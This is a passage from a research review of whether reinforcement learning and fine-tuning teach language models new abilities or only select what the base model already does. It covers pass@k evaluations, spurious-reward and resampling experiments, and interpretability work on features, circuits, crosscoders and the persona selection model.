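Wen, Liu and colleagues made this objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). They proposed a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning before it) are correct. Another language model judged the reasoning. By this measure, a Qwen2.5-32B model trained with RLVR stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems even at 1,024 attempts.

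Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and read some of the reasoning themselves, looking at questions that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, which contains school maths questions, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for 5 of 6, excluding an ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Luck therefore explains few of the base model's successes on GSM8K, but the AIME sample is too small to settle the dispute. Wen and colleagues' automatic judge could also make mistakes, perhaps by favouring the fuller explanations that trained models tend to write.

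This objection is weaker for coding problems, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in their coding experiments, although the models they started with had already received some fine-tuning.

Wen and colleagues' explanation of how RLVR improves reasoning is also compatible with selection. Sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, so rewarding right answers makes sound reasoning more common, even though the reward depends only on the answer. For this to work, the model must already produce some sound reasoning.

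### Gains without a useful reward

If training mostly draws out what a model can already do, the reward may not need to carry much information. Shao, Li and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with either correct rewards, rewards for wrong answers, or rewards assigned at random. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, correct rewards raised accuracy by 29.1 points, rewards for wrong answers by 24.1, and random rewards by 21.4.

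A random reward can't teach a model mathematics. Shao and colleagues trace its effect to clipping, which stops a training update from raising a token's probability further once it has risen by a set proportion, such as 20%. A probability of 90% can't rise by 20%, so clipping never limits increases for a token that likely, but it often limits them for rare tokens. Over many random updates, this favours what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code to work through a problem, even when it can't run the code, and its answers are more accurate when they include code. Random rewards raised the share of responses with code from 65% to more than 90%.

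Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from the same training, and some got worse. They had no equally useful habit for the training to amplify. The result is therefore strong evidence for selection in one model family and a reason for caution about the rest of the literature, much of which relies on Qwen models. A gain after RLVR shows that the model learned from the reward only if a random reward fails to produce the same gain.

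Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, removed training altogether. They sampled from a base model in a way that favours responses to which the model itself gives a high probability:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{pow}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 4$$

This is the reweighting formula with the base model's own log-probability as the reward and $\beta = 1/(\alpha-1)$, so it uses no checker or outside information.

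Lowering the sampling temperature makes likely tokens more likely at each step, which is different from making likely whole responses more likely. Suppose a response can start in two ways. Opening A has a probability of 40% and leads to a single continuation. Opening B has a probability of 60% and leads to ten equally likely continuations, so each full response that starts with B has a probability of 6%. If we raise the probability of each token to the fourth power and rescale, the model picks A about 16% of the time. If we do the same to the probabilities of whole responses, it picks A 99.5% of the time. Working on whole responses can therefore favour a less likely opening when its probability is spread over fewer continuations.

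Nobody can list every response to compute these probabilities, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their program repeatedly cuts a response at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing its probability with the old one's. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% for RLVR. On HumanEval, a coding test outside that RLVR model's training data, resampling scored 57.3% and RLVR 53.7%. Resampling uses several times as much computation per answer, but it kept more of the base model's variety, so unlike RLVR it didn't lose coverage at high $k$.

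Resampling therefore achieved most of the single-attempt gain in this model without changing any weights. This doesn't show that RLVR finds the answers in the same way, or that resampling would match RLVR on problems the base model almost never solves.

### Why hard problems teach nothing

Many RLVR projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several responses to the same problem. If response $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

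$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every response fails, all the advantages are zero, so the problem contributes nothing.

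Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the chance that a group of $G$ responses contains both successes and failures:

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

With 16 responses, the chance that at least one is correct is 81% for a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, but 1.6% for one that it solves once in a thousand attempts. With plain RLVR, the model therefore learns mostly from problems that it can already solve in a small number of attempts.

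Cai and colleagues tried to get around this with a curriculum. They gave their model 256 attempts at each training problem and picked some it rarely solved and some it never solved. They had a teacher model write solutions to these, fine-tuned their model on the solutions, and then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the process three times.

Curriculum training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points across five starting models and three mathematics benchmarks, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had failed 538 problems in total, and the curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these. The curriculum-trained models still failed 350 problems, so they must have lost 38 that the starting models could solve.

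This is the clearest growth in coverage among the 2026 experiments, but each model was also trained on between 60 and 103 teacher solutions over the three rounds. That is too few to teach much mathematics from scratch, but it may be enough to teach a model a method or a more reliable way to set out its work. Cai and colleagues compare the full procedure only with the starting model and plain RLVR, so their results don't show how much the teacher's solutions would have helped without the reinforcement learning.

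Some of their numbers may also be unreliable. They give DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B a score of 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt, but DeepSeek reported 86% for the same model. The test may have cut responses short or parsed answers incorrectly. If so, some of the "new" solutions may be ones the model could already produce, now in a form the test could score. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they count 86 unsolved problems before training, but its benchmark scores imply about 53, so the totals may overstate the improvement.

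### Longer runs and larger models

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, argued that earlier RLVR runs had been too short and too narrow. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. They kept a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed without limiting how much it could change in total.

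The trained model solved some logic puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. Coverage grew most on tasks where the starting model was weak. It stayed flat or shrank on some mathematics benchmarks where the starting model was already strong, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

The puzzles are among the best evidence for expansion, since many have answers that are hard to guess and the model trained on its own attempts. But the starting model had already been through SFT on another model's reasoning about mathematics and code. It may have failed some puzzles because it didn't know what form the answer should take. Testing it with a few worked examples in the prompt would help distinguish these failures from an inability to solve the puzzles.

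In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran RLVR on a trillion-parameter base model without prior SFT. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They describe this as a discovery phase followed by a sharpening phase. If they are right, studies that look only at the end of a run, or that start from a model already past the early phase, could miss the discovery phase.

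The early rise is harder to dismiss than a gain at pass@16, because a base model that fails a problem 1,024 times could solve it only very rarely, if at all. But if the base model seldom finished its answers properly, it could have gained coverage just by learning to do so. The reward included a point for using the required format, and Tang and colleagues raised the limit on response length from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens during this stage. They attribute the rise to "dormant" patterns from pretraining, and they call the model's pretrained knowledge a "rigid upper bound" on what reinforcement learning can reach. Discovery in their sense is therefore close to selecting the rarest behaviours the model already has.

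### Reinforcement learning before SFT

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. They applied RLVR to these early checkpoints, either directly or after SFT. At 4 billion tokens, direct RLVR raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. It also raised pass@32, which Bansal and colleagues call expansion.

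When SFT came first, it raised pass@32 substantially, and RLVR then lowered it slightly. The final model still had wider coverage than the starting checkpoint. Bansal and colleagues suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so RLVR could only refine them.

The rise in pass@32 doesn't show that the model learned to solve anything new. If every problem went from a 2% to an 18% success rate, pass@32 would go from 48% to nearly 100%, although the starting model could already solve every problem. Selection predicts a rise in pass@$k$ unless $k$ is large enough for the starting model to solve nearly every problem it can, and 32 attempts are far too few at a 2% success rate.

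Other results also show that RLVR depended on pretraining. A checkpoint's pass@k predicted its performance after RLVR well. Direct RLVR helped less on the harder MATH problems. On these, pretraining on 10 billion more tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text increased the gain from RLVR much more than making the model four times larger did. Some runs from the earliest checkpoints, which had 4 to 10 billion tokens of pretraining, did not improve at all, and the reported results leave those runs out.

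### Agents that search

Reinforcement learning may have more room to expand the abilities of an agent that can use tools, because the agent's later steps depend on what it found in earlier ones. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it must first identify the director and then search for that person. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measures success with PASS@(k,T), which limits the number of attempts, $k$, and the number of searches in each attempt, $T$. If $T$ is too low, extra attempts can't make up for the missing search.

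They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, once with GRPO and once with SFT on model answers to the same questions. They then tested the starting model and both trained models on 100 new questions that needed two linked searches, allowing 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt. The starting model solved 77 questions, the GRPO model 81 and the SFT model 73. The GRPO model solved five questions that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved.

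The numbers are too small to support Zhai and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do. If training had no effect and each of the six questions was equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. The GRPO model also went from 78 solved to 81 in the last 150 training steps, a change almost as large as the whole effect, while its training reward showed no upward trend. The evidence for a difference between the GRPO and SFT models is stronger. The GRPO model solved nine questions that the SFT model failed, and the reverse was true of only one.

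A test without searches shows how much guessing can matter. On questions that ask the model to compare two things, many of which have only two plausible answers, the SFT model solved 67 of 100 in 64 attempts and the GRPO model solved 24. Guessing was less effective on the linked questions, but the GRPO model still solved nine and the starting model three.

The training run also had many more chances to find a rare strategy than the test did. It generated 16,000 responses, so a strategy that the starting model used once in a thousand responses would have turned up about 16 times, while 64 attempts at a test question would miss it 94% of the time. Zhai and colleagues describe the mechanism as reweighting strategies that the model already had.

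*KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, reports a much larger effect. The team trained GLM 4.5 Air, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, to search large document collections. In one test, the model writes reports on 65 biomedical questions, and each report is scored by how many of the expected facts it contains. Three rounds of training raised the average score of a single report from 66 to 85. The better of two reports from the trained model scored higher on average than the best of 16 from the original model.

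The paper presents this as proof that the agent solves problems in two attempts that the original can't solve in sixteen, but an average of graded scores can't show that. An agent could raise the average by reliably including one more fact in every report, without answering any question the original couldn't. A better case for expansion is that each expected fact is a separate target, and a report containing nearly all of them may be extremely rare in the original model's output even if each fact is common, as in the earlier example of ten features.

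On a second task, which asks for a single hard-to-find name or fact, the team looked at training questions that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts. After one round of training on other questions, the agent solved 37.2% of these failed questions at least once in 16 attempts. The original model might also have solved some of them if given another 16 attempts. If it answers a question correctly 5% of the time, it has a 44% chance of failing 16 times in a row and a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 16. Without a second set of attempts from the original model, we can't tell how much of the 37.2% came from training.

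*KARL* also reports an experiment that helps show what improved. During long searches, the agent has to summarise its own history to save space. When the original model did both the searching and the summarising, accuracy was 44%. This rose to 54% when the trained model wrote the summaries, but only to 46% when the trained model did the searching and the original wrote the summaries. With the trained model in both roles, it was 57%. Much of the gain therefore came from better summaries. The original model could already summarise to some degree, and this skill matters more the longer a search goes on.

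### When coverage grows

Since a softmax gives every answer some probability, "could not" always means "could not within a certain number of attempts". Cai and colleagues show how to work out what a run of failures rules out. If a model fails $k$ independent attempts, we can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below $1 - 0.05^{1/k}$. The formula gives these limits for the largest budgets in the 2026 studies:

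| Study | Attempts | Success rate still possible after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| *KARL* | 16 | 17% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 32 | 8.9% |
| Zhai and colleagues | 64 | 4.6% |
| Cai and colleagues | 256 | 1.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | 1,024 | 0.3% |

A success rate of 4% is more than enough for reinforcement learning to work, so the studies with the smallest budgets can't distinguish selecting an existing behaviour from creating a new one. They can show that training made an agent much better, as it clearly did in *KARL*.

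The main difference between the positive and negative findings is how familiar the task was to the starting model. Coverage shrank or stayed flat mostly on standard mathematics and coding problems, where the models had seen much similar material and the reward was all or nothing. It grew on *ProRL*'s unfamiliar puzzles and early in the *Ring-Zero* run. But reinforcement learning can also fail when a task is too unfamiliar, as it did at Bansal and colleagues' earliest checkpoints. It seems to add the most when the model has the parts of a solution but rarely puts them together.

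Giving partial credit for those parts helps, and so does using a reference model that is updated during training. If the reward is all or nothing and the model never succeeds, the first success has to come from something else. In Cai and colleagues' curriculum, a teacher supplied it, so their result is better evidence for demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning than for reinforcement learning alone.

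The puzzles in *ProRL* are the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve without a teacher during training. But nobody can be sure what the starting model had already learned from its earlier data. Only tests on models pretrained on controlled data could remove that doubt.

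## What does fine-tuning change inside the network?

Tests of outputs can show that a tuned model solves more problems than its base model, but not whether it relies on computations learned in pretraining or on ones added by fine-tuning. To find out, researchers compare the insides of the two networks. Most of this work uses small models, and much of it concerns SFT, DPO or RLVR rather than full RLHF.

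### Features, steering and ablation

For each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process what is already there. The numbers the network computes for a particular text are called activations. Unlike the weights, they differ from one text to the next.

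Networks seem to represent many concepts as directions in the space of activations, which researchers call features. There can be more features than dimensions, so they overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to separate them. It rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $f_j(x)$ is how active it is, and $b$ is a constant vector. For any one text, nearly all the $f_j$ are zero. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most.

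A feature can be active without affecting what the model writes, so researchers also intervene. In steering, they add a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs and check whether a behaviour appears. In ablation, they remove a feature or a component and check whether the behaviour disappears.

If fine-tuning selects behaviours the base model already has, it should change only how much the model uses each of its existing features and components. A feature or computation with no counterpart in the base model would be evidence that fine-tuning reshapes the model.

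### Does the old machinery survive?

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO makes GPT-2 medium less toxic. Each MLP layer in this model has 4,096 pairs of vectors, and its output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i g(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $g$ is a function that stays close to zero for negative inputs. The key $k_i$ determines how strongly pair $i$ responds to the current text, and the value $v_i$ is what the pair then adds to the residual stream. Lee and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to recognise toxic comments. They then picked out the 128 value vectors closest to the probe's direction. Many of these made swear words and insults more likely.

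Lee and colleagues found that DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. The toxic vectors had barely changed, but they were activated less because many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the residual stream away from the keys that activate them. When the researchers made seven of those keys ten times larger, the score rose to 0.458. The results would have supported the reshaping account if training had erased the toxic vectors or built a component that detects and blocks insults.

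This shows that the toxic vectors still worked, but not that the intervention simply undid DPO, since larger keys would presumably make the original GPT-2 more toxic too. The training data also made it likely that the vectors would survive DPO. The preferred responses were GPT-2's own most probable continuations of Wikipedia sentences, and the rejected ones were deliberately toxic, so the model had little to learn except what to avoid. A harder test would use preferred responses that the model rarely writes.

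Small changes in the weights can have a large effect on behaviour. The toxicity score more than halved, even though every part of the network kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original weights (1 means the two point in exactly the same direction).

Nobody can be sure what GPT-2 learned in pretraining. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* by controlling the pretraining data. In their main experiment, they pretrained a small transformer to count how often a given letter appears in a string. Most of the counting examples used the letter a, and they varied the share that used b from 0.1% to 30%. They then fine-tuned the model to count only b.

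In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. Jain and colleagues wanted to know whether fine-tuning would add a small adjustment to the old ability, delete it, or make more use of another ability the model already had.

The model used the shortcut when it was available and b had been rare in pretraining. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count a's and made it worse at the new task. Probes could usually still read the number of a's from its activations. Jain and colleagues call such an adjustment a "wrapper" and conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying abilities.

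Their results also include exceptions. In one experiment, they wrote a counting program directly into a network's weights. The program attended only to the letter a, but fine-tuning changed this attention pattern when the learning rate was larger and the data contained no shortcut. Similarly, a model with very little training on b could still learn to count b's properly if the learning rate was high enough and the shortcut sometimes gave the wrong answer. Fine-tuning can therefore build a new computation when no small adjustment of an old one will do. It is much harder to tell whether a preference dataset allows such shortcuts.

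Jain and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning deletes an ability, using models that write short children's stories. They trained one model to stop writing plot twists and compared it with a second that had never seen twists in pretraining. A classifier found twists in 12% of the stories from each. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the first model wrote them in 56% of its stories and the second in 31%. The samples seem to have been tiny, since nearly all the percentages are multiples of a sixteenth, but the training loss showed the same difference in speed. After 3,000 steps, the second model wrote twists in 81% of its stories, so it learned the skill too.

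### The same circuit with more parts

In larger models, researchers have to find the computation because they can't write it themselves. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for the attention heads that LLaMA 7B uses to keep track of objects. A typical prompt lists the contents of seven boxes and ends with "Box F contains the". LLaMA gave the right object 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic scored 82%, although the task involves no arithmetic.

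To find the relevant heads, Prakash and colleagues replaced the activations along one path at a time with those from a scrambled prompt, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. They found a circuit of 72 heads. Some heads compute the position of the right object in the list, others pass this position on, and a final group uses it to retrieve the object's name. With all other heads disabled, the circuit matched the full model's 66%.

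In the arithmetic-tuned models, the same 72 heads reached 73% and 72% accuracy by themselves, and each group of heads kept its earlier function. Ten random circuits of the same size scored close to zero. If the tuned models had learned a new method, the old circuit should have failed in them, or its heads should have changed function.

That leaves much of the improvement unexplained. In the model that scored 82% overall and 73% with the old circuit, fine-tuning had improved the circuit by 7 percentage points, and the remaining 9 points depended on other heads. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic-tuned models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included all or nearly all of the original 72. The additional heads did the same kinds of work, so fine-tuning had kept the method but used about a hundred more heads to carry it out.

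In a further test, copying the output of the final group of heads from a tuned model into LLaMA raised LLaMA's accuracy to the tuned model's level. The result shows that the two networks still encode the information in compatible ways. It is weaker evidence about where the improvement arose, because these heads output the name of the object, so copying their output is close to copying the answer.

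All three groups concluded that fine-tuning mostly reuses what is already in the pretrained model. However, none of them studied on-policy reinforcement learning, and each looked at one narrow task.

### Tracking features through a reinforcement learning run

Training a separate SAE for each stage of training is little use for comparison, because feature 500 in one dictionary has no connection to feature 500 in another. Du, Tang and colleagues avoided this problem in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026) with a method called Fixed-SAE Track. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO and saved 13 checkpoints, one every 50 steps from step 0 to step 600. They then trained a single SAE on activations pooled from all 13, so every feature kept the same direction throughout. The dictionary had 12,288 features, of which 32 could be active at once.

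Only about ten features changed substantially in average activity between the start and end of training. Those that became more active responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of new steps. Those that became less active responded more to the objects and units in a problem, and to connecting phrases.

Drift was also concentrated near the output. The largest change at layer 27, one of the last in the network, was 0.060, compared with 0.013 at layers 6 and 13. But elsewhere the study reports a drift of 0.47 for one feature at layer 27, so the pattern across layers is easier to trust than the reported sizes.

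Some of Du and colleagues' results suggest that the change was not as small or gradual as they describe. About 86% of the total increase in feature activity happened in the first 50 of 600 steps. By the end, the active features overlapped with the original set by 0.716 on the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If the two sets were the same size, about one in six of the original features had been replaced.

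Other reinforcement learning algorithms gave fairly similar results. Across four of them, the correlation between features' drifts averaged 0.42, and the main features moved in the same direction. Formatting features also became more active in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but Du and colleagues got clear results from ablation only in the smallest model.

### Better answers or better formatting?

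The reward in this study required a correct answer inside answer tags or a LaTeX box. Du and colleagues therefore scored responses in two ways. Strict accuracy requires both the right answer and the right format, while lenient accuracy ignores the format. They then steered the starting model by adding the directions of the features that training had amplified, at four different strengths. The table gives the strongest setting and the one that worked best:

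| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in the right format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Steered at strength 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Steered at strength 20 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

Steering reproduced the whole gain in strict accuracy without changing any weights, and random directions didn't. Du and colleagues say in their abstract that steering recovers about 80% of the gain, but in this test it did slightly better than reinforcement learning. The confidence intervals imply that the test had 120 problems, so under the strict rule the starting model got 6 right, the steered model 23 and the trained model 21. The comparison slightly favours steering, because Du and colleagues chose the best of four steering strengths on these same problems.

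Most of the gain came from formatting. Under the lenient rule, training raised the number of correct answers only from 33 to 37. Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy multiplied by the share of answers in the right format. If lenient accuracy had stayed at 0.275, better formatting alone would have produced about 87% of the increase this product predicts. In one example, the starting model correctly calculated the answer, 7, but left out the tags. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and included the tags.

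This is good evidence for selection, but of a rather trivial behaviour. The starting model was a tuned assistant that already boxed its answer in 9% of responses, and it is uncontroversial that training can make such a behaviour more common.

Longer training had a larger effect. Progress had seemed to stop in the first run because the learning rate had fallen almost to zero by the end. Du and colleagues restarted from that point and trained for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate. Lenient accuracy reached 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the starting model in this test, and 98% of answers were in the right format. The rise in lenient accuracy is modest and would amount to 13 more correct answers on 120 problems, but better formatting can't explain it.

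To see whether such gains were beyond the starting model, they took 29 school maths problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 samples. But these problems were never very hard for it, since it solved them in 23.5% of single attempts on average. The problems qualified because the starting model's most likely answer was wrong. The result provides little evidence about problems that a model almost never solves.

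A comparison with prompting also suggests that training does more on harder problems. On GSM8K, a few worked examples in the prompt raised the pretrained model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly the 76.0% that reinforcement learning achieved. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, a little more than a third of the way to the 61.4% that reinforcement learning achieved.

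### Could a dictionary miss a new feature?

Fixed-SAE Track could in principle detect a new feature, meaning one that is never active in the starting model but becomes active later. Du and colleagues do not report a count of such features. They also announce a synthetic test, with target features known in advance, of whether reinforcement learning can create new ones, but neither the main text nor the appendix includes its results.

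The dictionary leaves 52% of the variance in the starting model's activations unexplained, and 54% in the trained model's, so a new feature could easily lie in that remainder. Du and colleagues also collected the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so a feature that only matters halfway through a solution would be hard to find. When they trained other kinds of SAE on the same activations, the amplified features matched only loosely, with a cosine similarity of about 0.30, compared with about 0.05 for random directions.

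A crosscoder is a more direct way to look for features that only one model has. It is an SAE that reads the activations of two models at once and describes both with the same feature activities, but gives each feature a separate direction for each model:

$$x^{\text{base}} \approx b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad x^{\text{tuned}} \approx b^{\text{tuned}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{tuned}}$$

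If the base model doesn't use feature $j$, the length of $d_j^{\text{base}}$ should shrink to zero during the crosscoder's training. Researchers found many such features with early crosscoders and took them for concepts that fine-tuning had introduced.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that most of these apparently new features could be artefacts. The usual training objective penalises the length of every vector the crosscoder uses. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the tuned model and 0.05 in the base model, and the crosscoder minimises the squared error plus 0.2 times the length. The best lengths are then 0.9 for the tuned model and exactly 0 for the base model, so the feature appears to be new although the base model had a weak form of it. The crosscoder may also describe a concept with one feature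 in the tuned model and a combination of others in the base model, which again makes a shared concept look new.

To catch such cases, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly new feature could explain the base model's activations, compared with the tuned model's. The standard crosscoder had labelled 3,176 features in Gemma 2 2B, Google's small open model, as exclusive to the chat version, but most failed this test. Before NMR, biochemists had the same problem telling whether a rare protein shape was new or had already been present.

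Some features passed, however. A crosscoder that limits the number of active features, without penalizing vector length, found more that did. These features respond to false information, personal questions addressed to the model, and various reasons for refusing a request. Minder and colleagues also found that such features help explain why the two models predict different text.

These are the best candidates for new features in a real chat model, but they don't prove that RLHF created any. Google's chat tuning included SFT as well as RLHF, and it introduced markers for the user's and the assistant's turns, which the base model would not have needed to represent. Minder and colleagues also compared the two models at a single middle layer, so a feature that the base model computes a few layers later would look new.

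Base models already refuse many harmful requests. If the chat model has specific features for refusal, training may have changed how the network produces this existing behaviour.

Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake and miss features that are exclusive to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trace this to the training objective, which rewards features that help describe both models, so the crosscoder learns shared features first. They confirmed the problem with artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. Their solution, reserving part of the dictionary for each model, recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually also produced more false alarms.

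Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared models from different companies. One feature that appeared only in Alibaba's Qwen3 8B represented agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and steering with it switched censorship on or off. Llama 3.1 8B had one for American exceptionalism. Such differences can come from pretraining as easily as from fine-tuning, so they don't show what fine-tuning adds. A dictionary with entries reserved for exclusive features will also fill them even if neither model has any, so the researchers separately checked whether a feature's effect could carry over to the other model.

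### What does reward attach itself to?

*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) studies models trained on preferences. It defines a learned feedback pattern as a difference in activations that results from this training and makes the model's outputs score better. To find such patterns, Marks and colleagues trained small models for three goals: positive film reviews, helpful and harmless answers, and, as a contrast, toxic answers.

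Marks and colleagues then trained SAEs on the five MLP layers whose weights had changed the most. These were mostly late layers, as in Du and colleagues' study. For the film reviews, they compared sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They used probes on the SAE features to estimate how much reward each word would have received, then compared these estimates with the true reward.

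These probes can reveal that a model has learned the wrong lesson from its feedback, but not whether that lesson uses old or new features, because the SAEs were trained only on the tuned models. A model pretrained on internet text surely distinguishes "great" from "awful" before any RLHF. Running the same probes on the base model would show how much of the pattern was already there.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (first published in May 2026), Han, Chalmers and Izmailov trained language models to move through a maze in which some symbols earned a reward and others a punishment. The symbols had no emotional associations, so only the reward distinguished good ones from bad. The researchers extracted one direction for rewarded moves and another for punished moves from the trained models' activations. These directions were nearly opposite.

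The punishment direction affected much more than behaviour in mazes. It made words about failure and impossibility more likely and aligned with representations of negative emotions. Steering with it on unrelated tasks made models describe themselves negatively, doubt their answers, refuse requests and keep going back over their reasoning. The reward direction had the opposite effects. Han and colleagues interpret the pair as an estimate of how well things are going for the model's goals, but do not claim that the model experiences anything.

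Steering with these directions also worked on models that had not been trained on the maze, so the directions already had their broad effects before that training. This supports the selection account. The effects largely persisted when Han and colleagues used SFT instead of reinforcement learning, so they don't require rewards.

But in the models without maze training, the direction did not respond to good and bad moves in the maze. The model already had a measure of how well things were going, but training had to connect it to the maze. The model learned that this particular symbol meant things were going well.

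Du and colleagues found something similar with reasoning. They identified a small set of features that seemed to matter for arithmetic. Ablating them in the trained model lowered its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 0.358 to 0.242, while ablating a set of formatting features changed it by less than 0.01. Scores on tests of general knowledge and logic barely changed. The arithmetic features had a direction in the shared dictionary, so Du and colleagues could try switching them on in the starting model. This raised accuracy by at most 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from reinforcement learning.

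The difference seems to be in timing. These features stay active while the trained model writes a solution, but fade in the starting model. Holding them at a constant level doesn't reproduce this, perhaps because arithmetic needs different features at different moments. Changes to the trained model's weights must keep the features active, but a list of features with their average activity doesn't show what those changes are.

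The same applies to a simpler case. Suppose that a base model has one feature for requests about poisons and another for declining politely, and that fine-tuning connects them. The second feature will be active more often, as selection predicts, and no dictionary will contain anything new. But the rule "decline if the request is about poisons" may not have existed in the network before. To find the rule and check whether it is new, researchers would have to trace how one feature activates another, as Prakash and colleagues traced the path between attention heads, in both the base and the fine-tuned model.

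## Does training pick out a character the base model could already play?

The internet contains text by careful doctors, bored teenagers and con artists, and a model that predicts it well must be able to write like any of them. Post-training may therefore select a whole character, the kind of writer the model imitates when it answers a user. This version of the selection account matters most for alignment because a character includes many behaviours, some of which never appear in the post-training examples.

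### From simulators to the Assistant

The 2022 essay "Simulators", by the pseudonymous writer janus, compared a language model to the laws of physics and the characters in its text to objects that move by those laws. On this view the model has no aims, but it can produce characters that do. Jacob Andreas argued the same year that predicting text well requires some representation of the author's beliefs and goals.

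Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots in 2023 as playing a role, and illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object before the first question, but a chatbot usually doesn't, so if the user reruns its last reply, it may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers. In the same way, many characters the chatbot could play fit the conversation so far, and each new sentence narrows the range.

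In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) named this idea and collected the evidence for it. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They use "persona" to mean a character that a model has learned to imitate, and "the Assistant" to mean the one that responds to users. In their account, pretraining gives the model a probability distribution over personas, which include real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Each post-training example then acts as evidence about the Assistant, raising the probability of personas that would have given that response and lowering the probability of the others.

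This amounts to Bayes' rule. If $c$ is a persona and $D$ is the set of training examples, each with a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, then

$$P(c \mid D) \propto P(c) \prod_{(x,y) \in D} p(y \mid x, c)$$

The formula for the ideal RLHF policy has the same form as a Bayesian update over personas, with responses in place of personas and $e^{r/\beta}$ in place of the likelihood. Marks, Lindsey and Olah recommend predicting what a tuned model will do by asking what the Assistant character would do.

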